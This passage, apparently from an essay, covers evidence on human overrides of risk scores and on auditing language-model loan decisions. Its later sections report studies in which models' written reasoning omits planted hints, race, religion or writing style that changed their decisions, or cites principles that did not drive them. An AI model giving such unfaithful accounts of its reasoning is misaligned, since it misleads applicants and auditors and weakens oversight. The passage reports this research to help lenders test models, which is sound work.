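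In *Striking a Balance*, Assamidanov and Powell (2023) used the random assignment of parole officers in Georgia to estimate how overrides affected people near the cutoffs between supervision levels. Overrides to a higher level reduced reoffending, and overrides to a lower level had no significant effect. Perhaps the officers recognised who would benefit from closer supervision, or perhaps it would have helped anybody near the cutoff. In either case, a lower AUC doesn't prove that the overrides did harm. This is less of a problem for lenders, since an officer who approves a loan by exception usually doesn't supervise the borrower more closely. The default rate on such loans is therefore a fairly clean test of the officer's judgement.

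### Deferring to the score

The opposite failure is to follow a score when there is good reason not to. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, studied bail decisions in which judges received a recommendation in only some cases. A recommendation of leniency increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in marginal cases. Albright suggests that the recommendation reduced judges' liability for mistakes. A loan officer has a similar incentive. If the officer makes an exception and A defaults, the officer will have to explain the decision, but if the officer refuses A, nobody will show that A would have repaid.

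In June 2017, a tool that helped American immigration officers decide whom to detain stopped recommending release. The change was no reason to think detainees had become more dangerous, but officers went on deferring to the tool. According to *Risk Assessment as Policy*, they became only slightly more likely to override a recommendation to detain, and supervisors more often overruled officers who wanted to release someone.

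More public scrutiny doesn't seem to make judges defer less to algorithms. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) found that judges facing re-election were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain just before the vote. Their decisions returned to normal soon afterwards, and defendants' misconduct hardly changed.

People sometimes notice a bad score. Chouldechova (2022) studied a child-protection hotline where a software fault made the tool show staff some wrong scores. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* reports that, in research on such errors, staff were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even though overrides needed a supervisor's approval. It also cites a 2024 experiment with the opposite result, in which people monitoring an algorithm were less likely to intervene on its least accurate recommendations.

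### The college admissions experiment

*Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* contains the most direct test of whether an arbitrary choice of model affects experts' decisions. It studied the 2021–22 admissions cycle at a highly selective American university. The researchers built two models that predicted an applicant's chance of admission from the same kinds of information, such as school grades and essays. They trained one on the previous year's applicants and the other on the previous two years'. The models were about equally accurate, but they placed 73% of the 19,545 applicants in different tenths of the ranking, and the average gap across all applicants was about one and a half tenths.

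For each application, admissions officers saw a score from 1 to 10 from one of two models, chosen at random. They didn't know which model had produced it. The researchers measured *algorithmic sensitivity*, their term for the average change in the chance of admission when officers see the higher of an applicant's two scores instead of the lower one. The experiment doesn't show how experts respond to information about uncertainty, because the officers saw no warning that the score was uncertain or that the other model disagreed.

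| Model that gave the higher score | Applicants | Admitted when officers saw the higher score | Admitted when officers saw the lower score | Difference in percentage points (standard error) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 7,166 | 4.5% | 4.2% | 0.29 (0.48) |
| Model 2 | 7,139 | 4.3% | 3.7% | 0.56 (0.46) |
| Either | 14,305 | 4.4% | 4.0% | 0.42 (0.33) |

None of the differences is statistically distinguishable from zero. Larger gaps between the two scores didn't produce larger effects, and the few significant results at particular gaps went in opposite directions. Among the 3,561 applicants whose scores differed and who got a 9 or 10 from at least one model, seeing the higher score lowered the chance of admission by half a percentage point on average, with no consistent pattern.

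*Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* concludes that the data rule out effects larger than about one percentage point. But only 4% of these applicants got in when officers saw the lower score, so a one-point effect would raise an applicant's chances by a quarter, from 4% to 5%. The experiment makes a large effect unlikely but doesn't rule out one that would matter to an applicant.

The experiment also doesn't show why the officers were affected so little. They may have ignored the scores, or they may have used them but discounted small differences. Admission rates rose steadily with the displayed score, but they would have done so even if no officer had looked at it, because the models predicted admission from the applications themselves. The experiment doesn't show that the officers chose well either, since admissions has no agreed right answer to check their choices against.

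The admissions officers were experienced and read whole applications, and no score automatically decided an application. A's lender uses a fixed threshold, so the choice between equally good models could decide A's case unless an officer intervened. The admissions result is therefore a reason to let someone read the file before the score decides the case, but it doesn't show that a loan officer would resist the score's influence as well as the admissions officers did.

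### Overriding unevenly between people

People can also depart from scores more readily for some groups than for others. When Kentucky gave judges recommended bail conditions based on risk scores, judges imposed harsher conditions than recommended more often for Black defendants than for comparable white ones, according to a 2019 study by Albright. In the Virginia courts where scores had most influence, racial gaps in sentencing grew, partly because judges were more lenient with high-scoring white defendants than with Black defendants who had the same score. In Ontario, *An Examination of the Professional Override* found that officers overrode 15.4% of risk levels, nearly always to a higher level, and that their use of overrides varied with gender, race and type of offence.

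Discretion can also narrow gaps. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, an algorithm for screening child-protection calls would by itself have produced a 20% gap between the investigation rates for Black and white children. Staff decisions reduced the gap to 9%. The bail judges who were more accurate than the algorithm also tended to treat white and non-white defendants with the same risk more equally. So a lender has to check whether its exceptions are fair. It could check whether officers approved people at the same rate when they had the same score and sent the same kind of explanation.

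Overrides can also depend on timing. In *Budgeting Discretion*, Pokharel, Das and Fowler (2026) studied caseworkers in St. Louis who assign homeless households to emergency shelter or to scarcer transitional housing. The caseworkers shifted their overrides towards whichever service had free places. They also made more overrides on Mondays and early in the financial year, though staffing and intake schedules might explain that.

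Pokharel and colleagues model an official who has only a limited number of overrides. If *V*(*t*, *k*) is the expected value of the next *t* decisions with *k* overrides left, the official should use one now only if the gain is at least

*V*(*t* − 1, *k*) − *V*(*t* − 1, *k* − 1),

where *t* includes the present decision. This is what the override would be worth if the official saved it.

Suppose a loan officer may make one more exception this month and has two applicants left. An exception for the second applicant has a 50% chance of gaining the lender £100 and otherwise gains nothing, so saving the exception is worth £50. If A comes first and taking the illness into account lowers A's risk to 8%, A's loan is worth £140, which is more than £50, so the officer should approve it. If the first applicant's circumstances lower the risk only to 14%, the loan is worth £20 and the officer should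 refuse it, although the same applicant might have got the loan at the start of the month. A limit on exceptions may restrain careless officers, but it makes each person's result depend on who else applies.

### Where people and scores did better together

The most encouraging evidence comes from child protection. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a randomised trial with 4,681 reports of suspected abuse or neglect. Teams of about five social workers decided which families to investigate, and for a random selection of families they could look at a score from 1 to 20. The score predicted from past records whether the authorities would place the child in foster care. The teams did not have to consult the score or follow it.

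Among children whose teams had access to the score, hospital admissions for injuries fell by 21% compared with the control group. The overall rate of investigation stayed the same, so the teams must have made better choices about which families to investigate. They didn't simply investigate the families with the highest scores. Their notes suggest that the score made it easier to piece together a family's history, and that they paid more attention to things it left out, such as recent changes at home. The gains were greatest in complicated cases.

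Grimon and Mills also estimate that the teams did better with the score than the score would have done alone. This estimate is less certain than the main result because the trial couldn't include a group in which the algorithm decided alone.

A second trial also shows that people can use a score well. In *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*, Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo (2026) randomised access to a score for 4,752 child referrals in Northampton County. Supervisors with the score directed more services and foster placements to the children at highest predicted risk, and later reports of maltreatment fell. There was no evidence that racial gaps widened. Neither trial isolates the effect of the overrides.

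Angelova and colleagues review mixed results from hiring and medicine. Managers who often overrode recommendations ended up with worse hires. Most of doctors' departures from guidelines on atrial fibrillation, a heart rhythm disorder, had no measurable justification in how patients respond to treatment. But as patients, doctors and their close relatives follow medication guidelines less than others do, perhaps because they know more. An algorithm's predictions made radiologists more accurate on average only when the radiologists also had contextual information about the patient.

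Much of the research on courts is weak. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in judicial decisions, cites an assessment that found a serious risk of bias in more than half of the studies it examined.

### Designing a better override

Requiring a written reason and a supervisor's signature is evidently not enough, since federal probation officers needed both. A stricter rule would allow overrides only for facts that the model lacks, such as A's hospital stay, and not for general unease about missed payments. Support for this rule is indirect. The better bail judges seem to have gained their advantage from such facts, and the child-protection teams probably did too, but neither study tested the rule itself. The officer would still need some reason to think that the fact predicts repayment, because the weaker judges also used facts that the algorithm lacked, and used them badly.

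If the officer assessed A's letter before seeing the score, the officer would avoid counting the 18% twice and would find it harder to invent a reason afterwards. But none of these field studies tested that order, and the child-protection teams apparently benefited from having the score while they talked. As a compromise, the officer could be told at the start which facts the score uses, in order to concentrate on the rest, and see the number only after recording a view of the letter.

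Some officers will be much better at this than others, which is a reason to keep a tally of how each officer's exceptions turn out, as Meehl suggested for clinicians. If an officer makes 50 exceptions and 5 of the borrowers default, the default rate is 10%, but its 95% interval runs from about 4% to 21%, which includes the lender's 15% threshold. With 200 exceptions and 20 defaults, the interval is about 7% to 15%. Most officers would need years to make 200 exceptions, so the lender may have to tally exceptions by type of explanation across all its officers instead.

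Even then, the lender would learn only about applicants whose letters persuaded an officer. To find out about the others, it could approve a small random sample of them. At an 18% default rate, this would cost an average of £60 per loan, or £6,000 for a hundred, and it would show whether the rejected applicants were worse risks than those who got an exception.

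## Whether reasons written by a language model show what it weighed

The lender might save its officers' time by giving A's letter to a language model, a system trained on large amounts of text to write replies. Unlike the equation behind A's 18%, the model can process the letter along with the rest of the file, return a decision and add reasons such as "The illness explains both missed payments, but the applicant's income has not yet recovered." Reasons that specific would be fairly good evidence that an officer had thought about A, but they are weaker evidence when they come from a language model, because it can write an equally specific paragraph for every applicant in seconds, whether or not the letter affected the decision.

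### Submitting the file with and without the letter

The lender can find out whether the letter made a difference by running the model on two versions of A's file. A careful test has five steps:

1. Prepare two files that differ only in the hospital stay. Deleting the letter would also remove a polite, well-written page, so it is better to replace it with a letter of similar length and tone about something irrelevant, such as a change of address.
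2. Run the model on each file many times, starting afresh each time. Most language models choose their words partly at random, so the same file can lead to different decisions and different reasons. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) warns against treating a single run as definitive evidence.
3. Record each decision, and ask for a number as well, such as an estimated risk of default.
4. Check whether each text only repeats the hospital stay or uses it as a reason.
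5. Compare the decisions and the reasons across the two files.

Suppose the model refuses A in 90 of 100 runs without the hospital letter and in 88 of 100 runs with it. Every text from the runs with the letter includes the sentence "I have considered the applicant's hospital stay," whether the model approved or refused, so the sentence can't explain why those runs ended differently. The decisions are not much more informative. The letter seems to have reduced refusals by two percentage points, but the 95% interval runs from an increase of about 7 points to a reduction of about 11. The lender would need about 1,900 runs of each version to measure the effect to within two points.

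A fact about A can also change the model's estimate of A's risk without changing its yes-or-no decision. *Can AI Judge You?* (2026) tested language models that screen job applicants. The models' scores from 0 to 100 distinguished between required qualifications in 39 of 56 combinations of job and model, but their yes-or-no decisions did so in only 15.

An auditor who wants to know about such letters in general can test many applicants once each. Suppose that, of 1,000 applicants, 40 get the loan only with their letter and 15 get it only without. McNemar's test uses just these two numbers, *b* and *c*:

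(*b* − *c*)² / (*b* + *c*) = (40 − 15)² / 55 ≈ 11.4.

If letters made no difference, this figure would exceed 3.84 only 5% of the time, so the letters almost certainly help on average. But that is another group rate, and the test can't show whether A's letter made a difference, because some of the 55 changes are random variation between runs.

### Outweighed or ignored

Two very different models could give the result of 90 and 88. One might take account of the illness but find the case against A too strong. Another might write about the illness and reach the same decision whatever the letter contained. To tell them apart, the lender can strengthen the circumstance step by step and run the model 100 times at each step. Here are invented results for two models, P and Q:

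| What the file contains about the illness | Refusals by P | Refusals by Q |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 90 | 90 |
| A's letter | 88 | 88 |
| The letter and a hospital certificate whose dates match both missed payments | 79 | 91 |
| All of that and a doctor's statement that A has fully recovered | 52 | 87 |
| All of that and the lender's own finding that only 8% of such borrowers default | 17 | 89 |

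P refuses less often as the evidence improves, so the original letter probably counted but wasn't enough. Q's results vary no more than chance would explain. Q might still respond to stronger evidence, but if even the lender's own default rate makes no difference, it is hard to see what else A could send.

The lender can also keep the letter unchanged and weaken the case against A elsewhere in the file, for instance by lowering the credit use until the model refuses about half the time. A modest effect from the letter is easier to see in this borderline file. If the letter always reduces the odds of refusal by the same proportion, a fall in the refusal rate from 90% to 88% on A's real file corresponds to a fall from 50% to 45% on the borderline one.

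A fact may also have no effect because another ground is enough for refusal, as with the applicant who had both a bankruptcy and a court judgment. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar V, 2026) describes a family that applies for American public housing with assets above the limit and a suitable home of its own. Either fact rules the family out, but a language model asked to explain the refusal mentioned only the assets. The paper tested 20 models on explicit rules like these, for which the changes that would reverse a refusal can be calculated exactly. In 37% of the explanations that fully stated at least one correct reason, changing the cited facts could not have reversed the refusal. For the strongest models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, changing the cited facts could have reversed it in 92% to 99% of cases with several grounds. If A's credit use is enough for refusal by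 itself, a letter that completely excuses the missed payments will not change the decision, so the lender should also test the letter together with lower credit use.

A model may also refuse on principle to act on a fact. *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce, 2026) tested 12 models on cases in which two patients need the same kidney and one of them has, for example, drunk heavily. The models rated that patient about as responsible for the drinking as people did, averaging 4.43 on a five-point scale compared with people's 4.42. But most people gave the kidney to the other patient, while the models mostly chose at random and judged it unfair to let the drinking decide. A paired test of the allocation alone might suggest that the models had overlooked the drinking. Similarly, a lender's model might accept A's explanation and still treat all missed payments alike. It would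 have taken note of the hospital stay but not weighed it, because the stay could not have changed the result.

### When a mention carries information

An early way to test explanations was to insert a word into a question, see whether the answer changed, and if so check whether the explanation included the word. Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2025) point out in *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* that a model can get a perfect score by copying the whole question into every explanation. Mentions are informative only if words that changed the answer are mentioned more often than words that didn't.

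Suppose the lender adds 100 different facts to files, one at a time, and 20 of them change the decision. One model mentions all 100 facts. Another mentions 15 of the 20 that mattered and 8 of the 80 that didn't. The model that mentions everything does better on the early test, with 100% against 75%, but its mentions are useless. Siegel and colleagues instead measure the correlation between mention and influence:

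(*ad* − *bc*) / √( (*a* + *b*)(*c* + *d*)(*a* + *c*)(*b* + *d*) ),

where *a* and *b* count the influential facts that the model did and did not mention, and *c* and *d* do the same for the others. For the selective model this is (15 × 72 − 5 × 8) / √(20 × 80 × 23 × 77), or about 0.62. For the model that mentions everything there is no correlation to measure. The sentence "I have considered the applicant's hospital stay" has the same defect if it appears in every reply.

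Siegel and colleagues compared 75 models and found that larger and more capable ones did better, but even a fairly large model could fail oddly. Qwen2.5-72B had to judge whether a description implied that an older man sweeping the ground was outdoors. It gave a 99.8% probability to the answer that this was unclear. When the researchers added the word "greyish" to describe a building that somebody else was entering, the model gave 93.8% to the answer that the man was outdoors. Its explanation mentioned the sweeping but not the colour.

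### What the written reasoning leaves out

Many models write out their reasoning step by step before they answer, which researchers call a chain of thought. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin and colleagues tested whether this reasoning mentions what influenced the answer. They planted hints, for example by suggesting a wrong answer in the question. The hints reduced accuracy by as much as 36 percentage points, but of the 426 explanations the researchers read for answers that followed the hints, only one mentioned the hint.

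Those models are now old. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues tried a similar experiment on reasoning models, which developers train to work through problems at length. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25% of cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 cases in which a misleading hint had influenced one of 12 newer reasoning models. The model acknowledged the hint in its reasoning but not in its answer in 55.4% of cases, and in neither in another 11.8%. The answer, which is all A would normally receive, acknowledged the hint in about a third of cases.

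Studies of hiring are closer to A's situation than tests with planted hints, which are artificial. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) gave models the same résumés with details that suggested a different race or gender. When the instructions were simple, warnings against discrimination nearly eliminated the differences in the models' decisions. When the researchers added realistic details, such as a description of the company or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates, interview rates differed by up to 12%, in favour of Black and female candidates. They also examined 63 résumés for which changing the race or gender had reversed Claude 4 Sonnet's decision, and found that none of the model's written reasoning acknowledged race or gender.

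The direction of such effects can change from one generation of models to the next. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) tested 14 models. The only 2023 model favoured White applicants by 2.12 percentage points, but the pattern shifted in later models. A lender therefore has to repeat its tests whenever it changes models.

The study most relevant to A is *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026), which covers loan applications. The researchers used one language model to suggest facts that might influence decisions and to write paired files with and without each fact. They then ran seven other models on up to 2,500 applications for loans, jobs or university places. They counted a fact as unmentioned if, in the cases where it had changed the decision, no more than 30% of the replies cited it as a reason. Unmentioned facts typically shifted approval rates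 by 2 to 6 percentage points.

One pair of loan applications differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. Claude Sonnet 4 refused one, citing debts that were too high for the applicant's income, and approved the other, citing good credit that outweighed the same debts. Across all 2,500 applications, it approved members of minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often. An applicant who saw only one of these replies would see a sensible financial reason and have no cause for suspicion.

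Two of the seven models also approved formally written applications 3 to 4 points more often, usually without mentioning the style. A's letter might therefore help because it is well written, even if the hospital stay has no effect, so the replacement letter needs a similar tone. Changing only one thing at a time is hard. Arcuschin and colleagues had to discard 42% of their candidate facts because a quality check suggested that the altered files also differed in other ways. To test the method, they secretly instructed one model to favour or penalise particular facts, and the method detected 85% of these biases.

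Most of these experiments test for influences that the reasoning omits. A worries about the opposite, that the reasoning includes a fact that had no influence. There is less evidence about that, but it does happen. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.2 had to decide whether a car should drive on and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to drive on, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve, so the principle can't have been the whole reason. The paper's overall findings are more encouraging.

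### Facts about the person or the group

A model might also read A's letter and still treat A as a typical borrower with missed payments. Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment by Stereotyping*, studied a similar problem with surveys of people's values. They gave seven models short profiles of 1,000 people, with details such as age, education and occupation, and compared the models' survey answers with the people's own. For 81% of people, GPT-5.1's answers were closer to the typical answers of the person's group than the person's own answers were. The figure would be about 50% if the model's answers varied as much as those of real group members.

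When the model received a conversation with the person instead of a profile, this figure fell to 32%. A's letter resembles a conversation more than a profile, so it might have the same effect. But a model can move away from the group average without predicting the individual's answers more accurately. The conversations, most of which were simulated, didn't make GPT-5.1 more accurate. The average correlation between its answers and people's real ones was 0.61 with profiles and 0.54 to 0.57 with conversations.

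*Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring* (2026) found that a model's scores for job candidates varied with perceived gender, ethnicity and education, which suggests it inferred competence from group membership. A lender could check for this by submitting the same hospital letter under names or addresses that suggest different groups. If the letter helps some groups much more than others, something besides the illness is affecting the result.

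### Looking inside the model

A language model calculates many intermediate values, known as activations, between reading the file and writing its reply. Researchers can train a small classifier, called a probe, to detect particular information in them. *Reading Between the Prompts* (2025) used probes on conversations in which users never stated their group but mentioned things stereotypically associated with one. The activations changed as if the user belonged to that group. Yet when the researchers asked the models directly about the user, no more than 2% of the answers mentioned the group. A probe might likewise detect A's hospital stay in a model's activations, but that would not show that the stay affected the decision, because a model can encode a fact without using it.

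Changing the activations is a better test of influence. Karvonen and Marks calculated the average activations for files that suggested each of two groups, such as Black and White candidates, and used the difference to find a direction **u** in which the groups differ. They then replaced each set of activations **v** with

**v** − (**v** · **u** − *m*) **u**,

where *m* is the midpoint between the groups. This leaves everything else about **v** unchanged but puts every candidate at the same point between the groups. Racial and gender gaps fell below 2.5 percentage points in all four models they edited. The edit also worked when a candidate's college suggested their race, although the researchers had derived the direction from a different set of files. A lender could try something similar with illness, which would be useful if A's file contained so many hints of it that nobody could remove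 them all.

Tools that only read activations have done less well at explaining ordinary decisions. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) asked one AI system to predict whether an edit to a prompt would change another model's behaviour. Its predictions were no better with any of three such tools than when it read the conversation alone. The tools often picked up both the relevant fact and the behaviour but rarely the connection between them. One of them, which describes activations in plain English, stated a causal link for only 0.6% of the edits that did change the behaviour. The same kinds of tools had worked well on models that researchers had trained to have a hidden quirk, perhaps because a quirk stands out more than the ordinary influence of a fact in the file.

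All of these methods also need access to the model's internals, which a lender that rents a model over the internet usually doesn't have.

### Why a model may be easier to check than an officer

Once an officer has read A's letter, nobody can find out what that officer would have decided without it. But a lender can run a language model with and without the letter as often as it likes. Karvonen and colleagues automated such experiments at a cost of about $1–2 per investigation, each with 5 to 15 altered prompts. In one case, a model misdescribed the range of a short computer function in 26 of 30 runs. When the investigators changed the names "max" and "min" in the code to "a" and "b", it made the mistake in only 1 of 30. At that price, a lender could afford to investigate every refusal that an applicant disputes.

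The lender can also test the model's reasons. *Position* (2026) describes a method that alters the factors identified as decisive in a model's reasoning. If the model's stated reason for refusing A is that A's income hasn't recovered, the lender can add payslips showing a full recovery and run the model again. If refusals stay at 88 in 100, either income wasn't the real obstacle or something else is enough for refusal. The lender could only ask a human officer what they would have done with the new payslips.

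Written reasons are also often better than the failures suggest. Mayne and colleagues tested whether a model's explanation of one decision helps others predict its decision in a similar case. They measured the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

If predictions are right 80% of the time without the explanation and 85% with it, accuracy has risen by a quarter of the possible improvement. Across 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, this share was between 11% and 37%. Explanations from other models that had given the same answer helped less, even when those models were stronger, so models may know something about their own decisions that other models don't. Karvonen and colleagues found no sign of this advantage when they trained two small models to predict their own and each other's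 behaviour. In Mayne and colleagues' study, between 5% and 15% of explanations were so misleading that all five predictors got the next case wrong.

Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, asked models how much weight they gave to each factor. The researchers first trained GPT-4o to make choices for 100 imaginary people, each with randomly chosen preferences, for example about the size and ceiling height of a flat. The weights the model reported correlated at 0.54 with the weights revealed by its choices. After training on examples of accurate reports, the correlation rose to 0.74. *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) describes improving written reasoning by training models on altered inputs. In one example, a trained model first gives its reasons for answering "yes", then says that it is deferring to the user's opinion and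 answers "no". A loan model with this habit might write that the hospital stay made no difference, which would be more useful to A than a claim to have considered it.

The lender can run these checks only if it has kept the exact file, instructions, settings and model version it used. If it rents the model and the provider withdraws that version before A complains, the lender can test only the replacement, which may treat the letter differently.
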